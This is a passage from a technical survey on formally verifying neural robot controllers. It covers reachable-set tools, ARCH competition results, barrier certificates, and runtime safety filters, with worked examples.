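This can turn a failed proof into a successful one. Suppose a policy makes the robot approach a wall at a speed v, in metres per second, equal to its distance d in metres, and d is between 0.8 and 2. With brakes of 2 metres per second squared, the robot has room to stop if d − v²/4 is positive. Checking the constraint against separate ranges for d and v gives a worst case of 0.8 − 2²/4 = −0.2, so the check fails. In a single graph, the upper line for v² over this range is 2.8v − 1.6, and v is still equal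 to d, so

> d − v²/4 ≥ d − (2.8d − 1.6)/4 = 0.3d + 0.4 ≥ 0.64

The worst case in the first calculation combined the shortest distance with the highest speed, but the two never occur together under this policy. The bound of 0.64 is exact.

Several steps of the closed loop can also go into one graph. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) does this with a program called CLIPPER. By default, CLIPPER computes a box of possible states at each step and starts the next step from that box, which is quick but discards the links between variables. If the check fails, it computes bounds back through all the steps to the start. It can also split the states at an intermediate step. With 96 boxes in each case, this made the volume of the final enclosure 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting region.

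Programs that accept only piecewise-linear constraints need a substitute for a curved one. A common test problem has a small spacecraft approach another one, with a speed limit that falls as the distance shrinks:

> √(vₓ² + v_y²) ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 · √(x² + y²)

*Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024) replaces both square roots with piecewise-linear expressions built from absolute values and maxima, which the solver Marabou can process. It also replaces the round docking zone, 0.5 metres in radius, with a square of side 0.7 metres that fits inside it. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) uses a linear approximation of the same speed limit. For the proof to apply to the original limit, any such substitute has to overestimate the speed and underestimate the distance.

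### Boxes, zonotopes, polynomials and solvers

Boxes can overestimate the set of states a robot can reach, even when the bound on each step is exact. If a square of possible states rotates by 0.1 radians, the smallest upright box around it is 9.5 percent wider than the square. If the program starts each step from the previous box and the states rotate by the same angle again, the box after 50 steps is about 93 times as wide as the original square, although the true set has only rotated. This is called the wrapping effect, and robots that steer are prone to it.

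Zonotopes avoid this problem for linear motion. A zonotope consists of a centre plus a sum of line segments, each multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1. Rotating the set rotates the centre and the segments. Variables that depend on each other can share these numbers, which preserves the dependence. In the first example, setting x = β gives u = −β, so x + 0.1u = 0.9β, which is the exact answer. The tool CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which allow products of these numbers and can therefore describe curved, non-convex sets.

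A Taylor model describes the current state as a polynomial in the starting state plus a small interval for the error. It works better for smooth equations of motion than for networks. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) explains that linear Taylor models become too loose as errors build up from layer to layer, while higher-order ones often require too much computation. The paper therefore uses backward linear bounds for the network and Taylor models for the physics. The upper and lower bounds must have the same slope so that together they form a linear Taylor model. The tool CROWN-Reach also combines the two methods.

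A mixed-integer program represents a ReLU network exactly by giving each undecided neuron a variable that is 0 for off or 1 for on, and a solver searches the combinations. Curved dynamics must first be replaced with piecewise-linear bounds. Satisfiability solvers search for a state that breaks the rule, or prove that none exists. One such solver, dReal, handles sines and exponentials, and its results hold up to a chosen tolerance δ.

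| Method | Nonlinearities it accepts | How it scales |
|---|---|---|
| Linear bounds with splitting (α,β-CROWN, CLIPPER) | ReLU, tanh, sine, products, roots | to large networks on graphics processors; many uncertain states mean many boxes |
| Polynomial zonotopes (CORA) | ReLU, sigmoid and tanh networks; nonlinear dynamics | well in few dimensions; cost grows with the state and the network |
| Taylor models (JuliaReach, CROWN-Reach) | smooth dynamics; a separate method bounds the network | cost rises with the polynomial's degree |
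| Mixed-integer programs (OVERTVerify, OvertPoly) | ReLU networks; dynamics only after piecewise-linear bounding | poorly; the worst case doubles with each undecided neuron |
| Satisfiability solvers (dReal, Marabou) | dReal: most smooth functions; Marabou: piecewise-linear ones | poorly; they make little use of parallel hardware |

Tracking only the lower and upper corners of a box around the reachable set takes even less computation. Ajeyemi, Jafarpour and Dall'Anese (2025) do this in *Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers*. Their controller solves an optimisation problem in every state, so they train a network to imitate it. Affine bounds on the network preserve part of the link between state and action, and simulating a single run of a system with twice as many variables gives a box at every moment. They then bound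 how far the trajectories under the network and the real controller can drift apart, and enlarge the box by that distance. They designed the method to be fast enough to use while the robot runs.

### What the tools proved in 2025 and 2026

The ARCH competition tests such tools every year on closed-loop systems with neural policies. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest results, with all tools run on the same server. Each number in the table is the time in seconds a tool took to prove the property.

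| Task | State variables | Hidden layers × neurons | Horizon (policy steps) | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep distance from a braking car | 6 | 5 × 20 | 5 s (50) | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Steer a unicycle to a goal | 4 | 1 × 500 | 10 s (50) | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Drive past an obstacle, standard training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s (30) | 411.6 | 134.9 | not proved |
| Same task, set-based training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s (30) | 2.3 | 22.5 | 7.6 |
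| Bring a quadrotor to a set height | 12 | 3 × 64 | 5 s (50) | 33.4 | 3,465.8 | unknown |
| Dock a spacecraft | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 s (40) | unknown | no result | unknown |

The two obstacle tasks differ only in how the policy was trained. Set-based training, which updates the weights using whole sets of possible states instead of single points, made CORA's proof about 180 times faster. The choice of tool made a smaller difference on this task. An engineer who expects to need a proof therefore has reason to plan for it during training.

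The quadrotor's six uncertain variables each range over ±0.4. CROWN-Reach divided this region into 1,024 boxes. JuliaReach could prove the property only when each variable's range was narrowed to ±0.004, and that run took about ten seconds. Covering the whole region with boxes of that size would take a trillion runs, or about 300,000 years on one machine.

None of these policies has more than a thousand neurons, and verifiers can analyse far larger networks in isolation. Analysing the repeated loop of policy and motion is harder. In one task, a cart balances a pole and the policy acts every 0.02 seconds, so ten seconds take 500 steps. CORA succeeded on this task only after shrinking each side of the starting region to 40 percent of its length, which left less than 3 percent of the region's volume.

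On the tasks in the *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025), progress over the past year was mostly in speed. The returning tools proved, disproved and left open essentially the same cases as before. JuliaReach's time for one double-pendulum proof fell from 40 minutes to 14.

Akinwande and colleagues tested six tools on the 2025 tasks after converting the equations of motion to discrete time. CLIPPER handled ten of the twelve cases, proving six properties and computing reachable sets for four properties that do not hold. CORA handled eight. The unicycle task shows that mixed-integer encodings scale poorly, with OVERTVerify taking 16,348 seconds and OvertPoly 3,941, while CLIPPER took 79. CORA took only 13, probably because its zonotopes, unlike CLIPPER's boxes, can turn with the vehicle. No tool solved the quadrotor or docking tasks in discrete time, although two of them prove the quadrotor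 safe in continuous time.

The way a model treats time can change whether a safety property is proved or found false. In the single-pendulum task, the policy acts every 0.05 seconds and holds its action in between. With this timing, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved the property. But immrax, which models the policy as reacting continuously, found a run that violates it. Akinwande and colleagues, with their time steps, also list the property as false. A certificate therefore has to state when the policy acts and how the model calculates the robot's motion between actions.

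The speed limit in the docking task must also hold between policy steps, which are one second apart. To check this, *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) adds the current thrust to the state, holds it constant for that second, divides the second into shorter segments and encloses the motion in each.

### Loose bound or unsafe policy?

If only part of an enclosure lies in the forbidden region, the answer is "unknown". *POLAR-Express* (2023), which describes a Taylor-model tool, distinguishes enclosures too loose to decide from computations that failed because of an error.

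In the docking task, simulated runs look stable, but CORA's enclosure grows until it is too loose to be useful. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the curved speed limit, since the equations of motion are linear and the network is simple. The limit cannot be the whole explanation, because JuliaReach proves that it holds when the starting velocities range over ±0.14 metres per second instead of ±0.28.

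The gap between the starting speed and the speed limit probably matters too. At the nearest permitted corner, 70 metres away along both axes, the limit is 0.403 metres per second and the highest permitted starting speed is 0.396. The check fails if the enclosure overestimates each velocity component by more than about 0.005 metres per second. An enclosure that ignored how thrust depends on velocity could widen by up to 0.083 metres per second in the first second, because the engines can apply 1 newton to a mass of 12 kilograms. With the smaller velocities, the highest starting speed is 0.198 metres per second, which is below the limit at any distance.

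An engineer should first search for a real violation to find out which case applies. α,β-CROWN does this before it computes any bounds. It takes many candidate starting states, moves each in the direction that reduces the safety margin, and returns it to the permitted region if it leaves. The corners of the starting region are worth trying early. In the ARCH tasks, one double-pendulum policy fails from the corner where all four variables are at their maximum, and the airplane policy fails from the equivalent corner within seven policy steps.

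Simulated violations also need checking, because simulators make numerical errors. CORA and JuliaReach enclose the simulated run in a narrow reachable set, and if the whole set breaks the rule at some moment, the violation is certain. When only the network is being verified, Ladner and colleagues rerun each reported counterexample in a fixed reference program. If the counterexample breaks the rule only within a tolerance of 0.0001, they do not use it to overturn another tool's proof.

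If the search finds no violation, the next step is to split the region into smaller boxes and see how the bound changes. In the interval example, the upper bounds for one, two, four and eight boxes were 2.59, 1.47, 0.91 and 0.63. The excess over the true value halves each time, so the bounds are approaching 0.35. More boxes will therefore prove that x stays within a limit of 0.5, but no number of boxes will prove it for a limit of 0.3. In that case, the box with the highest bound is the place to look for a violation.

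A different tool may also resolve an "unknown" result. CORA returned "unknown" for one double-pendulum policy, but CROWN-Reach proved the same policy safe in 67 seconds using 225 boxes, and JuliaReach proved it safe using 72 boxes.

A timeout is the least informative result, but the work done before it can still be used. By default, α,β-CROWN stops refining its bounds after six minutes. If it splits the starting region into boxes, the boxes it has finished are proved, and only those still on its list are undecided. The engineer can give the undecided boxes more time, search them for violations, or exclude them from the permitted starts and certify the rest.

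## Proving safety for all time with barrier functions

A reachable-set proof covers only the time up to its horizon. For a proof that covers unlimited time, engineers usually describe an invariant set with a barrier function, a function h of the state that is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside. To prove that the robot never leaves the set, they check how fast h changes in each state.

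### The conditions and the proof

Suppose the policy π is fixed and the state x changes at the rate f(x, π(x)). The function h proves the robot safe for all time if it satisfies three conditions:

1. h(x) > 0 in every permitted starting state.
2. h(x) < 0 in every forbidden state.
3. For some fixed α > 0, every state with h(x) ≥ 0 satisfies

> ∇h(x) · f(x, π(x)) ≥ −αh(x)

The gradient ∇h lists how strongly h depends on each state variable, so the left-hand side is the rate at which h changes as the robot moves. Condition 3 allows h to fall, but only slowly when h is close to zero.

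As long as h ≥ 0, condition 3 keeps ḣ + αh at zero or more. The rate of change of e^(αt)h is e^(αt)(ḣ + αh), so e^(αt)h never decreases. After t seconds, h is therefore at least e^(−αt) times its starting value, which is positive. If h ever reached zero, this bound would still hold at the first moment it did, so h would have to be both positive and zero. This is impossible, so h never reaches zero and the robot never enters a forbidden state.

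In time steps, condition 3 becomes

> h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ)h(x), with 0 < γ ≤ 1

After k steps, h is at least (1 − γ)^k times its starting value. Li and colleagues use the same argument for an energy-like function V that must stay below a limit. They also require the next state to lie in the box the verifier checked, because the proof does not cover states outside it. The argument can also allow for limited disturbances. If V shrinks by a tenth at each step and the disturbance adds at most 0.1 per step, a robot that starts with V below 1 keeps it below 1.

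The discrete version doesn't cover the motion between steps. The continuous version assumes the policy reacts at every instant, but a real policy holds each action until the next sample. *Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting* (Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues, 2026) adds a safety margin to cover this gap.

Some methods check the rate of change of h only on the boundary, where h = 0. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) requires h to be strictly increasing there. If h is only required not to decrease, its gradient must also be nonzero on the boundary. Without that condition, h = −x³ would pass the check even for a robot that drives straight through x = 0, because the rate of change of h is zero there whatever the robot's speed.

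Papers also differ in the sign of h, so an engineer may have to flip it before using one paper's function with another's software. Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022), in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, and Kranzlmüller and colleagues make h negative inside the set.

### When it is enough that a safe action exists

Often the engineer wants to know whether any policy could keep the robot in the set. For dynamics of the form f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the action, condition 3 then becomes

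> max over admissible u of ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −αh(x)

A function that satisfies this wherever h ≥ 0 is a control barrier function. It proves that the set is control-invariant, but not that the trained policy keeps the robot inside it. To certify the policy, the engineer must check the first version of condition 3, using the policy's action. Alternatively, a safety filter can use h to correct the policy's actions while the robot runs.

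The expression is linear in u, so its maximum lies at a corner of the set of admissible actions, and Li and colleagues check only the corners. If each actuator has its own range, there is no need to check every corner, because the maximum comes from driving each actuator to its limit in the direction that raises h. For an arm with seven torque-limited joints, this requires checking seven signs instead of 128 corners.

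### Curved constraints are allowed, but the constraint is rarely its own barrier function

The proof does not require h to be linear. The vertex test failed for the round pillar, with h = s₁² + s₂² − 1, because the gradient of h changes from point to point. The barrier condition can handle this because it uses the gradient at each state separately. At (1, 0), where the policy in the earlier example drives into the pillar, h is 0 and its rate of change is −0.8, so the policy fails the condition, as it should. However, checking the condition only at corners is no longer enough when h is nonlinear.

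For the robot facing the wall, the stopping curve from earlier gives a function that works while the robot moves toward the wall, h = d − v²/2b. The constraint itself, h = d, does not work, because the distance d changes at the rate −v whatever the brakes do. At 2 metres per second, condition 3 would require an α of at least 20 when the robot is 0.1 metres from the wall and at least 200 when it is 0.01 metres away, so no fixed α is large enough at every distance.

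A curved constraint can fail for the same reason. Suppose a robot drives at a constant 1 metre per second and can only steer. If it is at the edge of the pillar and facing the centre, h = s₁² + s₂² − 1 falls at a rate of 2, no matter how hard it steers. A valid barrier function must also depend on the heading and leave room for the turning circle.

*Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (2026) says that finding a valid barrier function is challenging when the robot's actions are limited. The hard part is finding a set that a well-behaved policy can keep the robot in. According to *Converse Theorems for Certificates of Safety and Stability* (2024), any smooth function that marks out such a set and has a nonzero gradient on its boundary satisfies a slightly more general version of the control barrier condition.

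### Sum-of-squares programming

If the dynamics are polynomial, a program can search for a polynomial h and prove its conditions at the same time. The method rests on the fact that a sum of squares is never negative. To show that a polynomial is nonnegative only within some region, the program combines squares with the inequality that defines the region. For example, 1 − x is nonnegative whenever 1 − x² is, because

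> 1 − x = ½(1 − x)² + ½(1 − x²)

Anyone can check such a proof by multiplying it out. To find one, the program writes each unknown sum of squares as mᵀQm, where m is a list of monomials such as 1, x and x², and Q is a matrix with no negative eigenvalues. Matching coefficients on both sides gives linear equations for the entries of Q, and a convex solver can search for a Q that satisfies them.

A theorem by Putinar guarantees that such a proof exists for every polynomial that is strictly positive on a suitable bounded region, but it doesn't limit the degree of the squares. The solver needs the degree fixed in advance, so if it finds no proof, the degree may be too low. Darboux, a standard test system with just two state variables, reportedly has no barrier function of this kind below degree 6.

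The matrices grow quickly with the number of state variables. For a polynomial of degree 6, Q has 10 rows with two state variables, but 680 with the 14 positions and speeds of a seven-joint arm. Searching for h and a policy together is also harder than checking a given h, because the unknown coefficients of h multiply those of the policy, which makes the problem nonconvex. Chaubey and colleagues fix some of the unknowns while they solve for the others, then switch. Each step is convex, but the procedure may not reach the best solution.

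If the dynamics contain sines and cosines, one can replace them with polynomial approximations on many small regions and prove the conditions for every possible approximation error. Chaubey and colleagues instead use the exact substitution described earlier, with the sine and cosine as extra state variables. They compared the two approaches on models of a turning vehicle and a planar multirotor. The exact version certified more of the state space and required less computation than the finest approximation they tested. FOSSIL 2.0, which searches for a neural certificate and a controller together, had reportedly failed to finish on either model within 10,000 seconds.

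### Training a network as the barrier function

A neural network can represent sets that would require a polynomial of very high degree, and it places no restriction on the dynamics. Training penalises violations of the three conditions at sampled states. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) first train the network to separate safe states from forbidden ones, with an extra penalty for the worst mistakes, and then gradually add the condition on the rate of change.

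Even if the penalty falls to zero at every sample, the conditions may fail between samples, so a trained network is only a candidate certificate. Researchers usually train in a loop. A verifier checks the candidate over the whole region, and if it finds a state that breaks a condition, the training program adds that state to the samples and trains again. The loop may never end, but if the verifier accepts a candidate, it doesn't matter how anyone found it. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), for example, language models propose the certificates, and a solver or the proof checker Lean verifies them.

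Kranzlmüller and colleagues do not need a separate verifier. They compute the penalty from guaranteed bounds over whole sets of states, so a penalty of exactly zero is itself a proof. The boundary h = 0 moves whenever training changes the weights, so the program has to enclose it again by splitting the state space and discarding pieces where h cannot be zero.

Other researchers train barrier functions without verifying them. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) addresses rules such as "don't tailgate", for which recording good driving is easier than defining the forbidden states. The learned functions made four simulated systems safer, including a quadrotor, but Yang and Sibai note that learning the functions gives up the guarantee that they are correct. A verifier could check whether the robot stays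 in the learned set, but it could not check condition 2 without a written definition of the forbidden states.

### A candidate, a counterexample and a repair

Suppose a robot's link is hinged at the bottom and must not tilt more than 60 degrees from vertical. Its tilt is q, in radians, and its angular speed is ω. Under the trained policy, ω changes at the rate −2 sin q − 2ω. The link starts with a tilt of at most 0.5 radians and a speed of at most 0.5 radians per second. Training has produced the candidate

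> h = 1 − q² − ω²

The set h ≥ 0 is a disc that contains every starting state and no tilt above 1 radian (57 degrees), so conditions 1 and 2 hold. The rate of change of h is 2ω(2 sin q − q + 2ω).

At q = 0.96 and ω = −0.28, h is 0 and its rate of change is −0.066, so condition 3 fails. A larger α doesn't help, since αh is zero there. With α = 1, the states that break the condition make up about 0.8 percent of the disc, so 100 random samples from it would miss them all almost half the time.

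In this state the link is tilted 55 degrees and swinging back toward vertical. It leaves the disc because it is speeding up, which is not dangerous. The counterexample shows that the candidate is wrong, but not that the policy is unsafe.

The repair is to give the set a shape that fits the motion. The policy acts like a spring with friction, so a natural choice is to limit the energy, ω²/2 + 2(1 − cos q), to its value when the link is at rest at 60 degrees, which is 1. This gives

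> h = 2 cos q − 1 − ω²/2

If h ≥ 0, then cos q is at least ½, so the tilt is at most 60 degrees. At every permitted start, h is at least 0.63. Its rate of change is

> −2ω sin q − ω(−2 sin q − 2ω) = 2ω²

This is never negative, so h never falls below its starting value and the link never tilts past 60 degrees. At the old counterexample, h is 0.11, which proves the policy is safe from there too.

A sum-of-squares program could find this proof, because replacing cos q with c makes h a polynomial of degree 2, and its rate of change is already a square. However, the proof has no margin for disturbances. Where ω is close to zero, so is the rate, and even a weak steady push can make it negative.

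### Checking a network over the whole region

For a neural barrier function, the verifier has to show that every state in the region either has h < 0 or satisfies condition 3, and that h < 0 in every forbidden state. Condition 3 is the difficult part because it multiplies the gradient of the network by the dynamics. By the chain rule, the gradient of a network with L layers is itself a product,

> ∇h = W_L D_(L−1) W_(L−1) … D₁ W₁

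where the W are the weight matrices and each D contains the slopes of one layer's neurons in the present state. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) notes that most methods rely heavily on satisfiability solvers, despite their poor scaling, and also assume a fully known model.

Vertovec and colleagues use linear bound propagation instead. They bound each neuron's slope between two lines, multiply the bounds layer by layer, and replace the dynamics with a tangent plus an error range. This gives an affine lower bound on condition 3 over a small simplex (a triangle in two dimensions), and the bound's lowest value is at a corner. If the bound is too loose to prove the condition, the program uses an upper bound to look for a violation. If that also fails, it cuts the simplex across its longest edge.

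They verified all six of their test cases, which had two to four state variables. Verification took between 1.7 seconds and 36 minutes on a graphics card with 6 gigabytes of memory, and the slowest case used about three million simplices. The largest network, with hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons, took 145 seconds. The solver dReal confirmed two of the networks in 635 and 1,820 seconds, compared with 1.7 and 5.8 seconds for the new method. dReal timed out on two others, including the largest.

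One of the six cases is a cart balancing a pole, where the rule limits only the cart's position. The formula that Vertovec and colleagues verify does not by itself keep the pole from tilting past 30 degrees. Their proof does not apply beyond that angle, because they checked only tilts up to 30 degrees. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring the whole set where h ≥ 0 to lie inside the checked region.

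These networks use tanh neurons, which are smooth. A ReLU network has kinks where its gradient jumps, and the boundary h = 0 usually crosses many of them. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) proves an exact condition for this case. Between kinks, the network is affine, so h has a constant gradient w in each such region. Under mild assumptions about the boundary, the robot never leaves the set if and only if w · f(x) ≥ 0 at every boundary point x in every region that the boundary properly passes through. An earlier exact method also had to check every combination of regions that meet at a point, which means 2ⁿ − 1 combinations for n regions.

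The program takes a safe state and a forbidden one, repeatedly bisects the line between them until it finds the boundary, and then moves from region to region through shared faces. It finds every relevant region if the boundary is in one piece. An optimiser then searches each region for a violation, and if it finds none, dReal tries to prove that none exists.

Of 24 candidate barrier functions for systems with fixed dynamics, the program proved 17 valid and 7 invalid. The earlier method confirmed only five, all for systems with two state variables, and otherwise returned "unknown" or ran out of memory. The table shows some of the results.

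| State variables | Neurons per hidden layer | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | valid | 4 seconds |
| 2 | 96, 96 | invalid | 13 minutes |
| 3 | 96, 96 | valid | 5.5 hours |
| 4 | 16 | valid | 10 seconds |
| 4 | 24, 24 | invalid | 6.3 hours |
| 6 | 8, 8 | valid | 6 minutes |
| 6 | 20 | valid | 5.5 hours |
| 6 | 12, 12 | invalid | 8.6 hours |

The number of state variables affects computation time more than the number of neurons does. With six state variables, a network of 20 neurons took as long as a network of 192 neurons did with three. A seven-joint arm has 14 state variables, far more than any system in either study.

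### Checking the certificate while the robot runs

A robot visits only a tiny part of its state space. Checking a six-dimensional space at 100 grid points per dimension takes a trillion points, while checking a single path takes only about 100. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) therefore verifies the certificate during operation, and only where the robot might go next.

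At each step, their monitor computes an enclosure of all the states the robot could reach within a chosen time, using only the limits on the policy's actions. If the enclosure contains no forbidden state, the robot continues. Otherwise, the monitor finds the boundary h = 0 between the robot and the forbidden state and checks the certificate's conditions in the affine regions along it. If a condition fails, the monitor triggers a fail-safe, such as a backup controller.

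They tested this on a simulated satellite approaching another, with six state variables and a new action every 0.1 seconds. A conventional verifier proved a certificate with two layers of 8 neurons in 50 seconds and one with four layers of 8 neurons in 253 seconds. It refuted a certificate with 16 layers of 16 neurons in 6 seconds, but reached no result after two hours for one with eight layers of 16 neurons. The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average and found violations in both the refuted and the undecided certificates.

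The check found more violations when it looked further ahead. For the refuted network, it raised a warning in 5 of 323 runs when it looked 4 seconds ahead and in 181 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. A warning means a condition fails somewhere the robot might go, so the robot's actual path may still be safe.

Henzinger and colleagues prove that a monitor of this kind warns in time if every check finishes before the next observation and looks ahead for as long as the fail-safe needs, plus two observation intervals. An average check time of 16 milliseconds doesn't show that every check finishes in time, because checks take longer when the robot is near the boundary and more regions lie within reach. Henzinger and colleagues also acknowledge that the fail-safe may not always act in time if the robot is already close to leaving the set. The monitor still relies on a model of the robot, and a passed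 check covers only the next few seconds, so nobody knows before the robot starts whether it will finish the job without a warning.

### When the search finds nothing

A failed search for a barrier function does not show that the policy is unsafe. The polynomial's degree may have been too low, training may have produced a poorly shaped function, or the verifier's bounds may have been too loose. In the link example, the candidate was wrong even though the policy was safe.

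According to *Converse Theorems for Safety and Barrier Certificates* (2017), some safe systems have no barrier function, but one always exists if the safe states are bounded, the starting states don't touch the forbidden ones, and the system is robustly safe, which means that it stays safe under small enough disturbances. *Converse Barrier Functions via Lyapunov Functions* (2020) proves a similar result using the theory of energy-like functions. *On the Converse Safety Problem for Differential Inclusions* (2022) states that, under similar conditions, a system is robustly safe exactly when a barrier function of a certain form exists.

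A robot that circles a point forever at its starting distance shows why robustness matters. If it starts within 1 metre of the point and the forbidden region begins at 2 metres, it is safe, but the slightest steady outward drift would eventually carry it past 2 metres. Kranzlmüller and colleagues require a barrier function to be strictly increasing everywhere on its boundary, which is impossible for this robot. The boundary would have to lie between 1 and 2 metres from the point, and a robot that crossed it inward would circle back to the same place, so it would have to cross outward somewhere on the way.

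A search for a barrier function covers only one family of functions, such as polynomials of degree 6 or networks with two hidden layers, so a failed search can't prove that no barrier function exists. If the safe states are bounded and the starting and forbidden sets are separate, such a proof would show that the system is not robustly safe, and an engineer should not approve it.

An engineer can simulate the policy from each counterexample that a failed search produces. If the robot stays safe, the barrier function probably has the wrong shape. If the robot breaks the rule, the engineer then needs to find out whether it can reach the counterexample state from a permitted start. If it can, the policy is unsafe, and no barrier function will satisfy all three conditions. If it can't, a smaller set that excludes that state may still work.

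## Correcting unsafe actions while the robot runs

A barrier function that certifies one trained policy may not certify the next version, so each retraining requires a new proof. Engineers can avoid this with a safety filter, a component between the policy and the motors. It receives the robot's state and the action the policy outputs, passes the action on if it is safe, and otherwise changes it. Engineers then prove a property of the filter instead of the policy, namely that it keeps the robot inside some invariant set whatever the policy outputs.

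*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that this proof gets no harder as the policy grows more complex, and that nobody has to repeat it when the policy changes. A person can also take the policy's place. The designers of the F-16 fighter's automatic crash-avoidance system needed a model of the aircraft and the terrain, but not of the pilot. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system detected the coming crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

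The engineer still has to supply an invariant set, a model of the robot, and a way to compute a correction in time.

### Finding the nearest safe action

The most common filter uses a control barrier function h, for which some admissible action can always keep the rate of change at −αh or above. For dynamics f(x) + g(x)u and a requested action r, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at each moment:

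> minimise |u − r|² over the admissible actions u, subject to ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −αh(x)

Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) developed this approach with cars in mind in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*. The problem is a quadratic program because the objective is quadratic and the constraint is affine in u. The constraint stays affine however curved h is, because ∇h is a fixed vector once the state is known. For example, avoiding a round pillar imposes a linear constraint on the action at each instant.

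With one barrier function and no actuator limits, the solution has a formula. Let η = ∇h · (f + gr) + αh. If η is zero or positive, the request is already safe and the filter passes it on. Otherwise

> u = r − η gᵀ∇h / |gᵀ∇h|²

For the pillar of radius 1 metre around the origin, h = |s|² − 1. Suppose that α = 1 and the robot's velocity equals its action. At (1.2, 0), h is 0.44 and its gradient is (2.4, 0), so the constraint is 2.4u₁ ≥ −0.44. If the policy's action is (−1, 0), which would drive the robot straight at the pillar at 1 metre per second, η is −1.96 and the filter changes the action to about (−0.18, 0). If the policy's action is (−1, 0.5), the filter changes it to about (−0.18, 0.5). The robot then slides round the pillar, because the filter changes only the part of the velocity directed at it.

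The gain determines how early the filter acts. A higher gain leaves the policy more freedom but requires the filter to update more often. With a gain of 1, the filter slows this robot to 0.75 metres per second when it is still one metre from the pillar. With a gain of 5, it still permits 0.92 metres per second at 0.2 metres. The filter holds each action until its next update, and at that speed and distance the robot would hit the pillar in 0.22 seconds. At the speed that a gain of 1 permits at the same distance, it would take 1.1 seconds.

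Enforcing several constraints at once usually requires a numerical solver, which can be too slow for very fast control loops. Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) divide the state space into regions, each with its own formula, so the filter only has to detect when the robot enters a new region (*Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation*).

### Safe but stuck

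Suppose the goal is at (−2, 0), directly behind the pillar, and the policy always requests a velocity equal to the goal's position minus the robot's. If the robot starts at (1.2, 0), the policy requests no sideways motion and the filter adds none. Along this line h decreases at a rate equal to its own value, so the robot never hits the pillar but never reaches the goal either. After five seconds it is 1.5 millimetres from the pillar and almost at rest.

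*Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the exact condition for such stalls. For this robot, stalls occur at the points on the pillar's edge where the policy's velocity points straight into the pillar. Changing the gain, or replacing h with another barrier function for the same set, does not move these points. In the plane, a bounded obstacle produces an odd number of stall points if they are isolated and nondegenerate. This fits the topological argument that no continuous policy can reach the goal from every side of an obstacle.

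The example has one stall point, and it is unstable. A robot at the pillar's edge and a thousandth of a radian off the line moves a radian around the pillar in about 3.5 seconds. Sensor noise would probably be enough to free a stalled robot.

A small change to the policy makes the stall much worse. If the policy corrects sideways errors four times as strongly as forward ones, it requests (−(s₁ + 2), −4s₂). This policy still reaches the goal from everywhere when there is no pillar, but with the pillar in place, any robot that touches the edge within 48 degrees of the line slides back to (1, 0) and stays there. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada, 2020) showed that this can happen even with linear dynamics and a single convex obstacle.

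*On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) studies programs that also include a condition for reaching the goal. It shows how to remove all the stall points these programs create inside the safe set, but only some of those on its boundary. Having the robot remember which side it chose, as described earlier, is the more general solution.

### When no permitted action remains

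For the robot facing the wall, the distance d has relative degree 2, so the quadratic program has nothing to adjust. High-order barrier functions deal with this by constraining the rate first. The engineer requires ψ = α₁d − v to stay at zero or above, which limits the speed in proportion to the distance. Since ψ does depend on the action after one differentiation, the usual condition applies to it:

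> u ≤ α₂(α₁d − v) − α₁v

With both gains set to 1, this constraint becomes u ≤ d − 2v. At 2 metres from the wall and 2 metres per second, the filter requires a deceleration of at least 2 metres per second squared, which is the most the brakes can deliver. The filter protects the set d ≥ v, the straight-edged set from earlier.

Raising α₁ to 2 recovers the metre that this set wastes at top speed, but it can leave the program with no solution. At 2 metres per second, the set's edge then lies 1 metre from the wall, which is the true stopping distance. The filter requires a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared there, which is more than the robot can produce, even though full braking would still stop it in time.

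Constraints can also conflict. Suppose a robot that controls its speed directly has a wall ahead and a cart approaching from behind at 0.5 metres per second. With a barrier function for each gap and a gain of 1, the robot's speed may not exceed the gap in front and must be at least 0.5 minus the gap behind. If both gaps are 0.2 metres, the robot must drive at no more than 0.2 and at least 0.3 metres per second, so no speed satisfies both constraints, although each can be satisfied alone.

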